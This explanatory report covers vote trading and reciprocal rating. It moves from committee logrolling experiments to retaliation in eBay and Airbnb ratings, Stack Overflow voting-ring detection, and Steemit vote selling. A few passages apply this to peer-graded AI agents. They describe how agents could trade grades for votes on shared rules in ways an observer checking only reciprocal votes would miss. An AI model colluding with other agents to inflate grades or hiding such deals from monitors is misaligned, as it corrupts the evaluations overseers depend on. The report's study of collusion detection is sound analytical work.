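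When groups of any size can trade, a stable outcome is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other outcome would be better for everyone. This is a weak guarantee, because the group's total can still fall. Casella and Macé point out that after the first trade in the Riker and Brams example, voters 2 and 3 could trade again and defeat W and V. The result is stable, but it leaves voter 1 with −8 and the other two with 5 each, so the group's total has fallen from 6 to 2.

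Tullock also expected trading to lead to the *Condorcet winner*, the outcome that would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote. If a Condorcet winner exists, it must be the outcome the committee would reach without trading, because any other outcome decides at least one proposal against the majority's wishes, and a majority would prefer to reverse that decision. Trading can therefore only lead away from the Condorcet winner or back to it. Casella and Palfrey show that trading always ends at the Condorcet winner with three voters or two proposals, but not in general.

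Often there is no Condorcet winner. In the first example, one majority prefers passing both proposals to passing neither, a second prefers passing neither to passing A alone, and a third prefers passing A alone to passing both, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, argued that the preferences that make trading possible are the same ones that produce such a cycle. That holds for three voters, but the five-member committees in Casella and Palfrey's experiment had both a Condorcet winner and profitable trades.

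### The laboratory experiment

Vote trades in real legislatures are hard to observe because both sides want to keep them secret, as *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016) notes. In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2017) tested the pairwise version of their theory on 85 students in committees of five. Each student started with one ballot per proposal and could see what every result was worth to every member. For two or three minutes, members posted offers to swap one ballot for another. Before a swap went through, the member who posted the offer saw how it would change the results and could still refuse. A computer then cast each ballot the way its holder would have wanted.

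The researchers used three sets of values, one with two proposals and two with three proposals. With two proposals, the theory predicted exactly two trades. In the first, two members would reverse both results and gain 37 and 20 points, while the other three would lose a total of 95 points. Two of those three would then trade to reverse both results again.

| | Two proposals | Three proposals, set 1 | Three proposals, set 2 |
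|---|---|---|---|
| Trades predicted per round | 2 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |
| Average trades made | 2.25 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Rounds that ended in a stable allocation | 76% | 64% | 64% |
| Trades that immediately benefited both traders | 17% | 26% | 18% |
| The same share under random trading | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The theory predicted the students' final ballot holdings better than the trades that led to them. It predicted that 14 of the 40 average ballot holdings would rise and 15 would fall, and all 29 moved as predicted. Yet most trades did not immediately benefit both traders, and over 40% had no effect on either trader's earnings. Students often collected extra ballots on the proposals they cared about most, even when these did not change the result. Casella and Palfrey suspect that the students wanted insurance against later trades. If so, it rarely helped, because only about 4–6% of trades left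 both traders better off at the end of the round than just before the trade.

The theory predicted the results of the votes less accurately. With all three sets of values, the committee most often reached the result it would have reached without trading, although the theory predicted a different result for the first three-proposal set. The extra ballots help to explain this, because once a side leads by more than one vote, swapping a single ballot can no longer change the result.

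The experiment could not test Buchanan and Tullock's optimistic case. In all three sets of values, the result without trading already gave the highest total earnings, so trading could not raise the total.

### What trading needs and mutual upvoting does not

Trading votes for votes requires at least two decisions, so that each voter can give way on one and win the other. With money, one decision is enough, but Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, found that in their model any buying and selling of votes ends with one voter in control. Each voter's stakes in the two decisions must also be unequal. If voter 1 gained 5 from A but lost 5 from B, passing both would leave her no better off. And the votes traded must be able to change the results, which is unlikely when one side is far ahead.

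Traders also need a reason to keep their promises. Casella and Palfrey avoid the problem by letting voters hand over their ballots, and *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (2023) assumes that committee members can make enforceable promises of payment. Few real committees allow either. In practice, traders can instead put both proposals into a single bill. In the first example, a bill containing A and B passes by two votes to one, and neither trader has to trust the other.

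But bundling gives power to whoever writes the bills. Casella and Macé describe an example from Câmara and Eguia in which each of three proposals gives one voter 3 points and takes 2 points from each of the other two. The proposals fail whether the committee votes on them separately or as a single bill. A chair can instead split each proposal in half and write three bills, each combining halves of two different proposals. Each bill gives two voters half a point and takes 2 points from the third, so all three bills pass and everyone ends up 1 point worse off.

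Repeated voting can replace formal enforcement of vote trades if members care enough about future votes. Casella and Macé describe repeated committees in which a member who breaks a deal loses support for her own later proposals. In Fischbacher and Schudy's laboratory committees, early bills passed more often than later ones, which fits the idea that members give fewer favours when less time remains to repay them.

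Peer-graded agents would usually grade one another repeatedly and have unequal stakes in each grade. Each agent cares much more about its own grade than about anyone else's, so "reward A" and "reward B" work like two proposals with different supporters. The group would usually lack separate decisions to trade across, but it would have them if the agents also voted on shared rules, as some groups of language models do, or competed for several prizes. An agent could then support a rule it disliked in exchange for a better grade, and an observer who looked only for agents returning each other's votes would miss the deal.

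Mutual upvoting is easier to sustain than vote trading in committees. Every vote in the ten-agent pool raises some agent's reward, so a vote is valuable even when the contest isn't close. Agents that must vote for someone also don't need a way to enforce promises, because they gain nothing immediately by dropping a partner.

When agents vote on how to divide a fixed pool of points, whatever two agents gain by voting for each other comes out of the others' shares. If a point is worth the same to every agent, the trade cannot make the group better off. The best argument for logrolling, that it lets people with strong preferences get their way on what matters most to them, therefore does not apply to a fixed pool.

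## Reciprocal ratings on eBay and Airbnb

On the auction site eBay, a trader could read the other trader's rating before writing their own. They could therefore respond in kind to a good or bad rating within hours, while a committee member who wants to return a favour has to wait for another vote.

### How waiting became a threat

*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) describes the rating system eBay used until spring 2007. After each sale, the buyer and the seller could rate the deal as positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published each rating immediately. A trader's score was the number of positive ratings minus negative ones, counting each rater once. Ratings earned as a buyer and as a seller counted equally. In one of the study's data sets, about 65% of traders had been both, so most buyers also had a seller's reputation to protect.

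Suppose a buyer receives a chipped vase. If she posts a negative rating, the seller can give her one in return. She can safely tell the truth if she waits until the seller has rated her, but the seller can wait too. A seller who always rates second threatens every dissatisfied buyer with retaliation without messaging any of them. Rating second also lets the seller return positive ratings. Some sellers wrote to buyers promising to do so, but they didn't need to, because anyone could look up how a seller had answered earlier critics.

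A seller's angry reply comes too late to change the buyer's rating, so it seems pointless in a one-off deal. Bolton and colleagues suggest that some sellers wanted revenge, while others wanted to deter future buyers from complaining. Retaliation also gave a seller something to bargain with, because eBay would withdraw both ratings if both traders agreed.

### The evidence from 700,000 sales

Bolton and colleagues analysed about 700,000 sales made in seven countries in 2006 and 2007. Buyers and sellers each left a rating in about 70% of sales. If they had decided independently, both would have rated in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of sales, but both did so in 64%. Sellers rated 87% of the buyers who had already rated them and 51% of those who had not.

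The table covers the sales in which both traders left a rating. A "problem" rating is one that was neutral, negative or later withdrawn.

| Ratings | Sales | Who usually rated second |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 451,227 | Seller, in over 70% |
| Both problem ratings | 4,924 | Seller, in over 85% |
| Problem rating from the buyer only | 3,239 | Buyer, in over 70% |
| Problem rating from the seller only | 357 | Seller |

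These figures imply that when a buyer complained first and the seller also left a rating, the seller's rating was a problem rating at least 81% of the time. The true rate of retaliation was lower, because the table leaves out sellers who left no rating and counts withdrawn ratings as problems. When the buyer's rating was positive, fewer than one seller in a thousand left a problem rating.

A bad deal can leave both sides unhappy, so some agreement between their ratings is innocent, but this agreement should not depend much on who rated first. The correlation between the two ratings (Kendall's tau, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement) was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. The comparison is imperfect because traders chose when to rate. Buyers with a complaint had a reason to wait for the seller's praise, which lowers the first figure. The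 speed of the replies also suggests retaliation. Sellers who left a negative rating did so a median of 0.8 days after a negative rating from the buyer and 3 days after a positive one.

Retaliation appeared in less than 1.2% of the sales that both traders rated. This figure understates the influence of retaliation, because sellers rarely need to retaliate when the threat keeps buyers quiet. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay sales. Yet in a sample from the American site, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were problem ratings.

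### Testing two remedies in the laboratory

Bolton and colleagues advised eBay on a replacement and compared two designs. One hid the ratings until both traders had submitted theirs or a deadline had passed. The other kept the open ratings but let the buyer add a detailed rating that the seller could not answer.

A few sites already hid ratings. RentACoder, where programmers bid for jobs, switched to hidden ratings in 2005. In data on 192,392 jobs, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. Average ratings did not change significantly, but programmers received fewer ratings. On MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, which also hid ratings, 18.7% of buyers' ratings were problem ratings. That is many times the American figure, but differences in Brazil's postal or payment services could also explain the gap.

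The laboratory experiment removed such differences. In April 2007, 192 students traded for 60 rounds, with 64 students under each rating system. In every round one seller faced three bidders, and the groups changed afterwards. The winning bidder paid automatically, and the seller then chose the quality of the product to deliver, from 0% to 100%. Since buyers could not cheat, sellers had no honest reason to rate them badly. Each rating cost the rater a small fee.

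| | Open ratings | Hidden ratings | Open ratings plus detailed buyer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who rated | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who rated | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Correlation between buyer's and seller's ratings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Chance of at least 90% quality from a seller with a score of 10 | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Market efficiency compared with open ratings | – | +16% | +27% |

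Both alternatives made buyers more willing to criticise middling quality, so a high score became a better guide to what a seller would deliver. Only the 27% gain in efficiency was statistically significant. The drawback of hiding ratings was that students rated each other less often once a rating could no longer prompt one in return.

Buyer and seller ratings were still correlated, at 0.41, when they were hidden. A seller who had delivered poor work could guess what the buyer would write and may have retaliated in advance. Hiding ratings cannot prevent this when the person being rated knows how good the work was.

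A seller on a real site who expects a complaint could also delay its publication until the deadline by not rating the buyer, and go on cheating others in the meantime. The experiment did not allow this, so it may have overestimated the benefits of hiding ratings.

### eBay's changes in 2007 and 2008

In spring 2007, eBay kept its open ratings and added detailed ones, which let buyers give sellers one to five stars on four points, such as the accuracy of the description. Sellers saw only the averages, and only after at least ten ratings.

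The open ratings barely changed, but buyers were more candid in the anonymous detailed ratings. Among buyers whose detailed ratings averaged one star, about 15% still gave the seller a positive open rating. This protected them from retaliation, as sellers gave a negative rating to only 0.4% of them, compared with 47% of those who gave one star and also left a negative open rating. Evidently, sellers either could not identify the buyers who had given them low detailed ratings or did not try to.

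In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Two studies found that buyers then got better service, but they disagree about why. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, attribute 49–77% of the improvement to poor sellers leaving the site or losing market share, and the rest to sellers who improved. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market transparency, adverse selection, and moral hazard*, found no increase in the number of sellers leaving and concluded that sellers had improved their behaviour. They compared service before and after the change using anonymous detailed ratings, since open ratings could have become harsher merely because buyers no longer feared retaliation.

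### The Airbnb experiment

Airbnb, a site where people rent out their homes, also used to publish each review as soon as it arrived. *Bias and Reciprocity in Online Reviews* (Fradkin, Grewal and colleagues, 2015) analysed an experiment on the timing of reviews that Airbnb began in May 2014. For a randomly chosen third of hosts, Airbnb hid each review until both guest and host had submitted their reviews or 14 days had passed. For another third, it published reviews immediately, with the same 14-day limit for submitting them. The analysis used only the first stay with each host during the experiment, because a review from that stay could affect later bookings.

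| | Published immediately | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | 60,743 | 61,018 |
| Guests who reviewed | 67.1% | 69.0% |
| Hosts who reviewed | 71.5% | 78.7% |
| Average rating from guests, out of 5 | 4.675 | 4.661 |
| Guests' ratings with five stars | 74.1% | 72.6% |

Hiding reviews lowered the average rating by only about 0.01 stars and the share of five-star ratings by only 1.5 percentage points. Fradkin and colleagues put the comparable fall in the eBay laboratory experiment at 7.7 points. Students in that experiment received poor quality much more often, whereas 97% of Airbnb guests who left a review said anonymously that they would recommend the place.

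The effect was much larger where someone had a reason to retaliate. When reviews were published immediately, a guest who read a critical review from the host was about 70 percentage points more likely to give fewer than five stars, after controlling for whether the host privately recommended the guest. Hiding the reviews removed almost all of that difference. Under immediate publication, criticised guests were also far less likely to recommend the place in an anonymous answer that Airbnb never displayed. That answer could not damage the host's public reputation, so some of the retaliation probably came from anger rather than calculation.

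Hosts became more candid as well. Among hosts who reviewed first and would not recommend the guest, the share who wrote something negative rose by about 12 percentage points. Holtz and Fradkin (2020) report in *Tit for Tat?* that the overall rate of negative text rose by 12% for guests and 17% for hosts. Much of the increase for hosts came from the extra reviews. The appendix to Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, shows that negative text rose by only 0.18 percentage points as a share of hosts' reviews, from about 3%. One-star ratings from guests fell by 31%, which suggests that many of them had been revenge.

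The number of reviews rose on Airbnb, although it had fallen in the laboratory. Writing a review was now the quickest way for users to see what the other person had written about them. The chance that a second review arrived within a day of the first rose by 39% for guests and 74% for hosts. The students had no such reason to rate, because the ratings they received appeared at the end of the stage whether or not they submitted one. Hiding ratings doesn't necessarily reduce participation if users can reveal the other person's rating by submitting their own.

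Fear of retaliation explained only a small part of Airbnb's high ratings. In a separate experiment, Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to guests who had not reviewed a new listing within nine days. The offer raised the share who left a review from 26% to 43%, and these guests gave fewer five-star ratings. Fradkin and colleagues estimated that if every guest left a review, the five-star share for new listings would fall by about 6 percentage points, compared with 1 point from hiding reviews.

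Some guests also continued to give polite ratings after the change. Even with hidden reviews, 20% of guests who would not recommend a place gave it four or five stars. Some guests told Airbnb that they liked the host and did not want to hurt them. Guests who did not recommend a place were more generous to hosts with few listings, whom they were more likely to have met, than to hosts with many. This is a kind of favouritism that doesn't depend on getting anything in return.

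Airbnb extended the new rule to the whole site in July 2014. Fradkin and colleagues found that the change in reviews did not help guests avoid poor hosts. Mantica suggests in *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* that the effect on ratings may have been too small to change demand.

### Partners who meet again

Hiding ratings until both are in stops each person from basing their rating on the other's, but both can read the ratings afterwards and respond the next time they meet. Hiding ratings doesn't change the threshold for exchanging favours in the ten-agent pool, δ ≥ c/b, because the threshold already assumes that partners choose without seeing each other's current choice. If a guest and a host have a one-in-fifty chance of meeting again, they can sustain a favour only if the giver loses at most a fiftieth of what the other gains. Colleagues who grade each other every week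 are almost certain to meet again, so they can sustain favours that involve a much larger loss for the giver.

None of these experiments tested hidden ratings between regular partners. The students changed groups every round, and the Airbnb analysis used one stay per host. The results are good evidence that hidden ratings reduce retaliation between near-strangers, but the prediction that they work less well in a fixed group is based on theory.

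eBay's anonymous averages should hold up better between regular partners, because they never reveal who gave which rating. Like secret votes, they work best with many raters. A single one-star rating lowers a seller's average from 5 to 4.64 after ten five-star ratings, but by less than 0.01 after 500.

The 2008 rule is harder to copy in a group of peers. eBay mainly needed to know how sellers treated buyers, so it could stop sellers from leaving negative feedback, but in a peer group every member's work needs a grade. An organiser could instead ensure that no agent grades its own grader. That would prevent direct exchanges between pairs, but not rings of three or more.

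## Detecting voting rings on Stack Overflow and similar sites

eBay and Airbnb made ratings harder to trade by changing what users could see before they rated. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, does not show users who voted for them. Friends can still agree to upvote each other's posts, so the site also searches its private voting records for suspicious patterns and cancels votes afterwards.

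### What reputation buys

Every user has a public score called *reputation*. Joel on Software's *A Dusting of Gamification* (2018), written by one of the site's founders, describes the original rules. An author gained 10 points for each upvote on an answer and lost 2 for each downvote. The voter also lost 1 point for casting a downvote, to discourage abuse, but lost nothing for an upvote.

A higher reputation lets users do more on the site. They normally need 15 points to upvote and 125 to downvote, although Stack Overflow (2025) has introduced "free votes" for newcomers below those levels. Users with the highest scores get many moderator tools. The score also affects how people judge a programmer's skill. Interviews in *Gaming Expertise Metrics* (2023) suggest that users may accept such scores as a measure of expertise even when they know the scores are flawed.

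Unlike the ten-agent pool, Stack Overflow creates new points with every upvote. Two users who vote for each other take no points from anyone else, so other users have less reason to notice or complain. The pair also give up nothing by voting, so only the risk of a penalty gives them a reason to stop.

### How users inflate their scores

For *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021) read 1,697 posts from the discussion boards where users report problems with the site, and found 74 that described ways of gaming reputation. Voting rings came up most often, but the researchers had found the posts by searching for "voting ring", so the count is poor evidence of how common rings are.

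In the simplest ring, one member asks a question, friends answer it and everyone upvotes everyone else. One post described students at a single university who had created dozens of accounts to ask bad questions, answer them with mostly plagiarised text and vote for these posts. Members with accounts too new to upvote can start by accepting each other's answers. The person who asks a question can accept one answer, which earns the answerer points, and members can repeat this until they all have enough reputation to upvote.

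Users also reported tricks for gaining points without ordinary upvotes. Someone with a question can offer a *bounty* of 50 to 500 points from their own score for a good answer, then award it to a friend who copied a stranger's answer. Some users collected 2 points at a time by making trivial edits to other people's posts.

A long run of votes from one account to another can have several explanations. One account may be a *sockpuppet*, an extra account whose owner pretends to be somebody else. The owner controls both accounts, so they need no favour in return and do not have to trust a partner. The accounts may also belong to colleagues who upvote each other, either because they made a deal or because they work on the same problems and read each other's posts. Or the voter may be an honest fan who found one excellent answer, looked up the author's other work and upvoted that too, expecting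 nothing back.

When two accounts vote for each other, it is less likely that one is just a fan of the other, but they could still belong to either two colleagues or one person with a sockpuppet. In *Provide explicit moderator tools to deal with sock puppets* (2012), a moderator admitted that the distinction was often unclear when friends or coworkers were involved. Moderators could have the votes cancelled and suspend the users, delete the extra account, or merge the two accounts. In doubtful cases they usually chose the first option, because a mistaken merge could give one person access to another's account.

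### Cancelling votes without proving a motive

Stack Overflow's *More Voting Anomalies* (2009) describes a script that had checked votes every day since December 2008. By March 2009 the site could also detect sockpuppets automatically, and it cancelled any voting pattern too far from the statistical norm.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues reproduce a later help page on the same process, which explains that the site cancels votes when one user votes on many of another user's posts within a short time. The site does this even when the cause is innocent, such as a fan's enthusiasm, so it can remove the points without deciding why someone voted. Moderators may investigate if the pattern continues or if two users do it to each other. Motive matters then, because the site treats deliberate inflation as abuse. One user with a score of 4,551 had lost 1,820 points in a single correction.

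Honest votes have also triggered the checks. Lear, a member of the site's staff, discussed a case in which one account had posted many answers to the same question as part of a site evaluation. Users who voted for several of those answers appeared to be favoring the author. Lear considered this a very rare exception, since people seldom have a good reason to answer one question many times.

Stack Overflow keeps the details of its tests secret so that users cannot adjust their behaviour to pass them. If the site announced that it cancelled more than five votes an hour for the same author, a ring could cast four to avoid detection. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning how many honest votes the site cancels. Moderators can see more, including a list of users who vote for one another unusually often. However, a contributor to the 2011 discussion *Should Community flag serial voting*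 thought that most moderators did not know about the list or did not check it regularly.

In 2009 the site promised to cancel a ring's votes without banning anyone, although it did delete sockpuppets. Cancellation alone is a weak deterrent. If the site cancels 80% of a ring's votes, a vote worth 10 points is still worth 2 on average, so the ring gains by trying. Moderators later imposed harsher penalties. In 2016 moderator Brad Larson told a user that he had deleted the user's account for joining a ring. The user's friends kept their accounts because they had contributed more to the site, but they lost the votes and received a strong warning.

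### Hacker News

Hacker News, a technology news site run by the startup investor Y Combinator, uses upvotes to rank stories. DeVault (2017), in *Analyzing HN moderation & censorship*, reported that the site had automated tools for detecting voting rings. Its automated tools could lower a story's rank or remove it from the listing without deleting it.

The site's moderator, who posts as dang, said the ring detector had apparently kept a story off the front page. The moderators removed the penalty when they learned of it, following their policy of interfering less with stories about Y Combinator and its companies. The removal does not show whether the votes were honest. Another user suggested that the detector might react when several people submit the same article, which is common with important news.

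In *I almost got banned from Hacker News*, Geerling tells other writers that the site eventually flags every upvote ring. An outsider cannot check this, because undetected rings receive no penalty. Stack Overflow users once had the same problem when one was surprised that the site had gone almost six years without a voting ring, and another wondered whether it had merely failed to catch any.

### Finding rings without seeing the votes

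Mazloomzadeh and colleagues tried to find rings from the outside. They used a public copy of Stack Overflow's data from September 2018, which included every post, its author, the time and whether the asker had accepted the answer. It did not include who had voted for whom, so they could not draw a vote graph. They used answers instead, on the theory that members of a ring often answer each other's questions. Their method had five steps:

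1. Select every pair of users who had answered at least one of each other's questions. This left 21,072 users and 50,331 answers.
2. Draw an arrow from the asker to the answerer for each answer.
3. Divide the graph into communities whose members interact mostly with each other.
4. Keep only the isolated communities, which have no arrows leading out to other users in the graph.
5. Flag an isolated community if its members also answered each other very quickly, accepted all of each other's answers or posted nearly identical material.

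For the third step they used the *Louvain algorithm*, which looks for the division with the highest *modularity*:

Q = (1/2m) Σ [A_ij − k_i k_j/(2m)]

The sum covers pairs of users i and j in the same community. A_ij is the number of answers the two have exchanged in either direction, k_i is the number user i has exchanged with everyone, and m is the total number of answers. The second term in the brackets is the number of exchanges expected if users kept their level of activity but chose their partners at random. Suppose two users have exchanged 13 answers with each other and none with anyone else. With about 50,000 answers in the graph, the expected number is 13 × 13/100,000, or about 0.002. The algorithm starts with each user in a separate community and moves users between communities as long as this raises Q.

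Modularity accounts for how active people are, but not for what they know. Two experts in an obscure programming language will answer each other far more often than chance predicts, so modularity doesn't fully account for honest behavior. A simpler measure is the density of arrows within a group, which *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) applies to scientists who ask to review one another's papers. Shared expertise can also raise density.

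Mazloomzadeh and colleagues tested their flags by checking users' public reputation histories for points the site had taken back. The table shows the results for six versions of the last step.

| What an isolated community had to do | Communities flagged | Users flagged | Users checked who had lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at least 10 answers and accept all of them | 29 | 69 | 69% |
| Exchange at least 8 answers, all within 24 hours | 37 | 111 | 73% |
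| Post questions with similar text | 33 | 81 | 41% |
| Post questions with similar code | 39 | 99 | 46% |
| Post questions and answers with similar text | 6 | 16 | 62% |
| Post questions and answers with similar code | 7 | 28 | 54% |

The number of users flagged depended heavily on the thresholds. When two accepted answers were enough, the first rule flagged 4,115 users instead of 69. Shortening the time limit in the second rule from 24 hours to one hour left only 3 of the 37 communities.

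The method misses some kinds of ring. If A answers only B, B answers only C and C answers only A, no two of them have answered each other, so the first step discards all three. It also misses friends who upvote each other's posts without answering each other's questions.

A second detector looked for sudden jumps in reputation instead of using the graph. An average active user gained about 15 points between one quarterly copy of the data and the next. The strictest version of the detector flagged 1,858 users who had gained roughly 2,000 points or more. Of the 91 whose histories the researchers checked, 87% had lost points at some time. But users can also gain many points quickly without cheating. *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users expertise* found that most answers earn few points or none, and that users get most of their reputation from a small number of very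 popular answers.

### Why later penalties are an imperfect test

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues report that about 60–80% of flagged users had lost reputation, though not everyone who lost reputation had cheated. The averages were 58% for the community detector and 78% for the jump detector. The journal version, *Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing* (2024), gives the same range.

Stack Overflow takes back points when it corrects serial voting, which may come from an innocent fan. It also takes them back when a voter's account is deleted, sometimes by the voter. The researchers treat these removals as a sign that the voter had cast suspiciously many votes. However, according to the help page they reproduce, the site delays deleting heavy voters' accounts so that staff can consider keeping their votes. Many removals may therefore come from ordinary users who had cast few votes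 before they left.

Popular authors are especially likely to lose a few points this way. If, for illustration, one voter in 500 later closed their account and each vote came from a different person, an author with 100 upvotes would have an 18% chance of losing at least one, and an author with 1,900 upvotes would have a 98% chance. Users flagged by the jump detector who had lost points had an average reputation of 19,190, equal to about 1,900 upvotes on answers. They had lost an average of 147 points, less than 1% of their score, so the 87% figure could partly reflect popularity. Users flagged by the community detector who had lost points had lost more, an average of 260 points from an average score of 5,501.

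The error rates in the study imply that about one in eight of the unflagged users in its sample had also lost points. The 73% for fast-answering communities is far higher, so that rule finds users whom the site is more likely to penalise.

The study also reports a *recall* of 89% for this rule, meaning that it caught 89% of the sampled users who had lost points. But the sample contained more flagged users than unflagged ones. If one in eight of the other 21,000 or so users in the graph had lost points, that would be about 2,600 users, compared with 81 whom the rule flagged, and recall would be about 3%. The true figure for rings could be higher or lower, since many of those 2,600 users may have done nothing wrong.

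The test can also make a detector look worse than it is, because a correct flag counts as a mistake if Stack Overflow missed the ring. The data also leave out users the site had already banned, who may have belonged to the most obvious rings. At least one member had lost points in 81% of the fast-answering communities, but every member had lost points in only 54%. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that the site may have overlooked the members who kept their points, but those members could also have been honest users who happened to answer a cheat's questions.

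Timing provides somewhat better evidence. Of the 30 fast-answering communities whose dates the researchers could compare, 80% had a member who lost points while the group was still exchanging answers. This would be expected if the site had noticed the same activity, but members of a group that lasted for years also had more time to lose points for unrelated reasons. A cleaner test is to plant artificial rings in real data and count how many a detector finds, as researchers have done for conference peer review.

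### When most flagged pairs are honest

Even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false accusations if collusion is rare. In an invented example, a site has 10,000 pairs of users who often vote for each other, and 1% of them collude. A detector that catches 90% of the colluding pairs and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones would flag 90 colluding pairs and 495 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
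|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding pairs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest pairs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged pairs, about 15%, are colluding. The detector classifies 95% of all pairs correctly, but a detector that never flagged anyone would classify 99% correctly. Catching every colluding pair would raise the share of correct flags only to 17%. To make half of the flags correct, the site would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

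The right response to a flag therefore depends on how much harm a mistake does. If the site cancels votes automatically, the 495 honest pairs lose some points. If it bans everyone the detector flags, it removes 990 honest users along with 180 dishonest ones, assuming that no user belongs to two pairs. That is a good reason for a person to investigate before the site suspends anyone.

A second test could reduce false accusations. If it had the same error rates as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would flag 81 of the 90 colluding pairs and only about 25 of the 495 honest ones, so about 77% of the pairs flagged by both tests would be colluding. The mistakes are likely to overlap, however, because two honest specialists in a small field may answer each other's questions within hours and also accept each other's answers. Checking both habits would therefore add less evidence than the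 calculation assumes.

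## Steemit and Bittensor, where votes pay from a common pool

Stack Overflow's points give users privileges and status, while Steemit, a blogging site that opened in 2016, pays authors in a cryptocurrency they can sell for dollars. Steemit stores every post, vote and payment on the Steem blockchain, a public ledger, so anyone can look up who voted for whom.

### How a Steemit vote becomes money

*Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (Li and Palanisamy, 2019) works out Steemit's payment rules from the site's source code. In August 2018 the system added about 53,800 new STEEM tokens to a reward pool every day, worth about $134,500 at the exchange rate the paper used.

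A vote's weight depends on the voter's *stake*, the tokens she has locked up in the system. She can cast about ten full-strength votes a day, or more at lower strength. A post collects votes for seven days and then receives a share of the pool in proportion to the votes' total weight. Until 2019 the author kept 75% of the payment and the post's voters split the other 25%.

Because a vote's weight depends on the voter's stake, opening extra accounts adds no influence. But the rule also gives every vote a cash value. Suppose a user's vote moves $1 from the pool to whichever post she chooses. The table shows roughly what she earns from it under the old split and under the one Steemit adopted in 2019.

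| Use of the vote | 75/25 split | 50/50 split |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for a stranger's good post | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| Votes for her own post | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Swaps votes with a partner of equal stake | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Sells the vote | $0.25 plus the price, which can reach $0.75 | $0.50 plus the price, which can reach $0.50 |

An honest vote here costs the voter up to 75 cents, whereas it cost nothing in the ten-agent pool. Swapping votes pays no more than voting for oneself, so its main advantage is that it looks less selfish.

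A skilled honest voter could earn more than the table suggests, because early voters received a larger part of the voters' share. If v is her vote, b the votes already on the post and T the final total, her part of that share was (√(b + v) − √b)/√T. The first person to put $1 on a post that ended with $100 received 0.25 × 100 × 1/10, or $2.50. To match the $1 from a self-vote, the first voter needed a post that would end with at least 16 times her own vote. She also had to wait 30 minutes or lose part of her reward to the author.

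Li and Palanisamy found that voting peaked six seconds after a post appeared and again just after 30 minutes. Nobody can read a post in six seconds, so many of the early votes must have come from programs that picked posts without judging them.

### Self-votes and swaps

Monteoliva Mosteiro (2018), in *Financial Incentives in Crowdsourced Content Curation*, calculated how fast a user's stake would grow if she posted filler ten times a day and gave each post a full vote. Using blockchain data from 21–25 July 2018, the thesis reports a return of 19% a year, although the inputs printed beside that figure give about 26%. Both figures are calculated returns rather than recorded earnings of self-voters. The return is in STEEM, which could lose value if filler drove readers away. If every holder did this, the pool would pay interest on stake, and authors with little stake would get almost nothing.

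*A Puff of Steem* (2018), by Monteoliva Mosteiro, Kiayias and two others, simulated 100 honest voters alongside 1 to 100 selfish ones. It concluded that profitable self-voting may make Steemit worse at ranking posts.

A user can disguise self-votes by spreading stake among sockpuppets that vote for one another. Some users proposed that repeated votes for the same account should count for less. That would also penalise loyal readers, and a ring could avoid the penalty by adding members.

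At least one group swapped votes on explicit, public terms. In its *SBI Upvote Report*, Steem Basic Income offered members $0.11 of credit for every $0.10 that their votes added to the group's earnings. It paid out through regular upvotes on members' posts, and told members that the exchange usually earned them more than self-voting.

### Buying votes from bots

A *bid bot* is a program that sells its votes. It collects payments until its voting strength recovers, then splits one full vote among the bidders in proportion to what they paid. Suppose the vote is worth $100 and the bids total $60. An author who bid $6 gets a tenth of the vote, which adds $10 to her post's payout, of which she receives $7.50. Because bidding is profitable, more authors will bid until the total reaches about $75. The bot then collects nearly $100, including its $25 share as the voter, and the authors gain only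 visibility.

Li and Palanisamy searched for vote sales in 539 million operations by 1.12 million users between March 2016 and August 2018. They looked for payments whose message contained only a link to one of the payer's recent posts, and checked whether the recipient voted for that post. They found 2,939,051 such payments, or 16.2% of all transfers. The busiest seller made 113,068 sales and earned nearly $1 million.

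A payment followed by a vote for the linked post is much stronger evidence of a deal than a pattern of mutual votes. But the method cannot detect swaps, which involve no payment, or sales in another currency. The 16.2% is also a share of transfers, not of votes or rewards. Users have made estimates for rewards. *What is the reward pool share of vote sellers, bid-bots and autovotes*, by crokkon, estimates that paid bots and vote sellers directed 33.4% of the pool on one day in August 2018. *Proof of brain or power of bid bot that is the question* estimates that bid bots took about 20.4% of the voters' share over that year.

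The bots owned little stake. Large holders rented them voting power, and one of these holders earned more than $1.5 million. Li and Palanisamy report that the same user stood behind the leading *witness*, one of the 21 operators who run the blockchain. Stakeholders elect the witnesses, who must approve any change to the rules, so some of the people who could have stopped vote selling were making money from it.

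Mishra found in *Decentralized Blockchain Governance and Collusion* that authors who bought votes earned $29 a week more than other authors, although less productive buyers may have lost money after paying for the votes. As more authors bought votes, the quality of contributions and the platform's market value both fell. Vote buying may not explain all of the fall in market value, since Steemit's value also depended on cryptocurrency prices in general.

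### The 2019 rule changes

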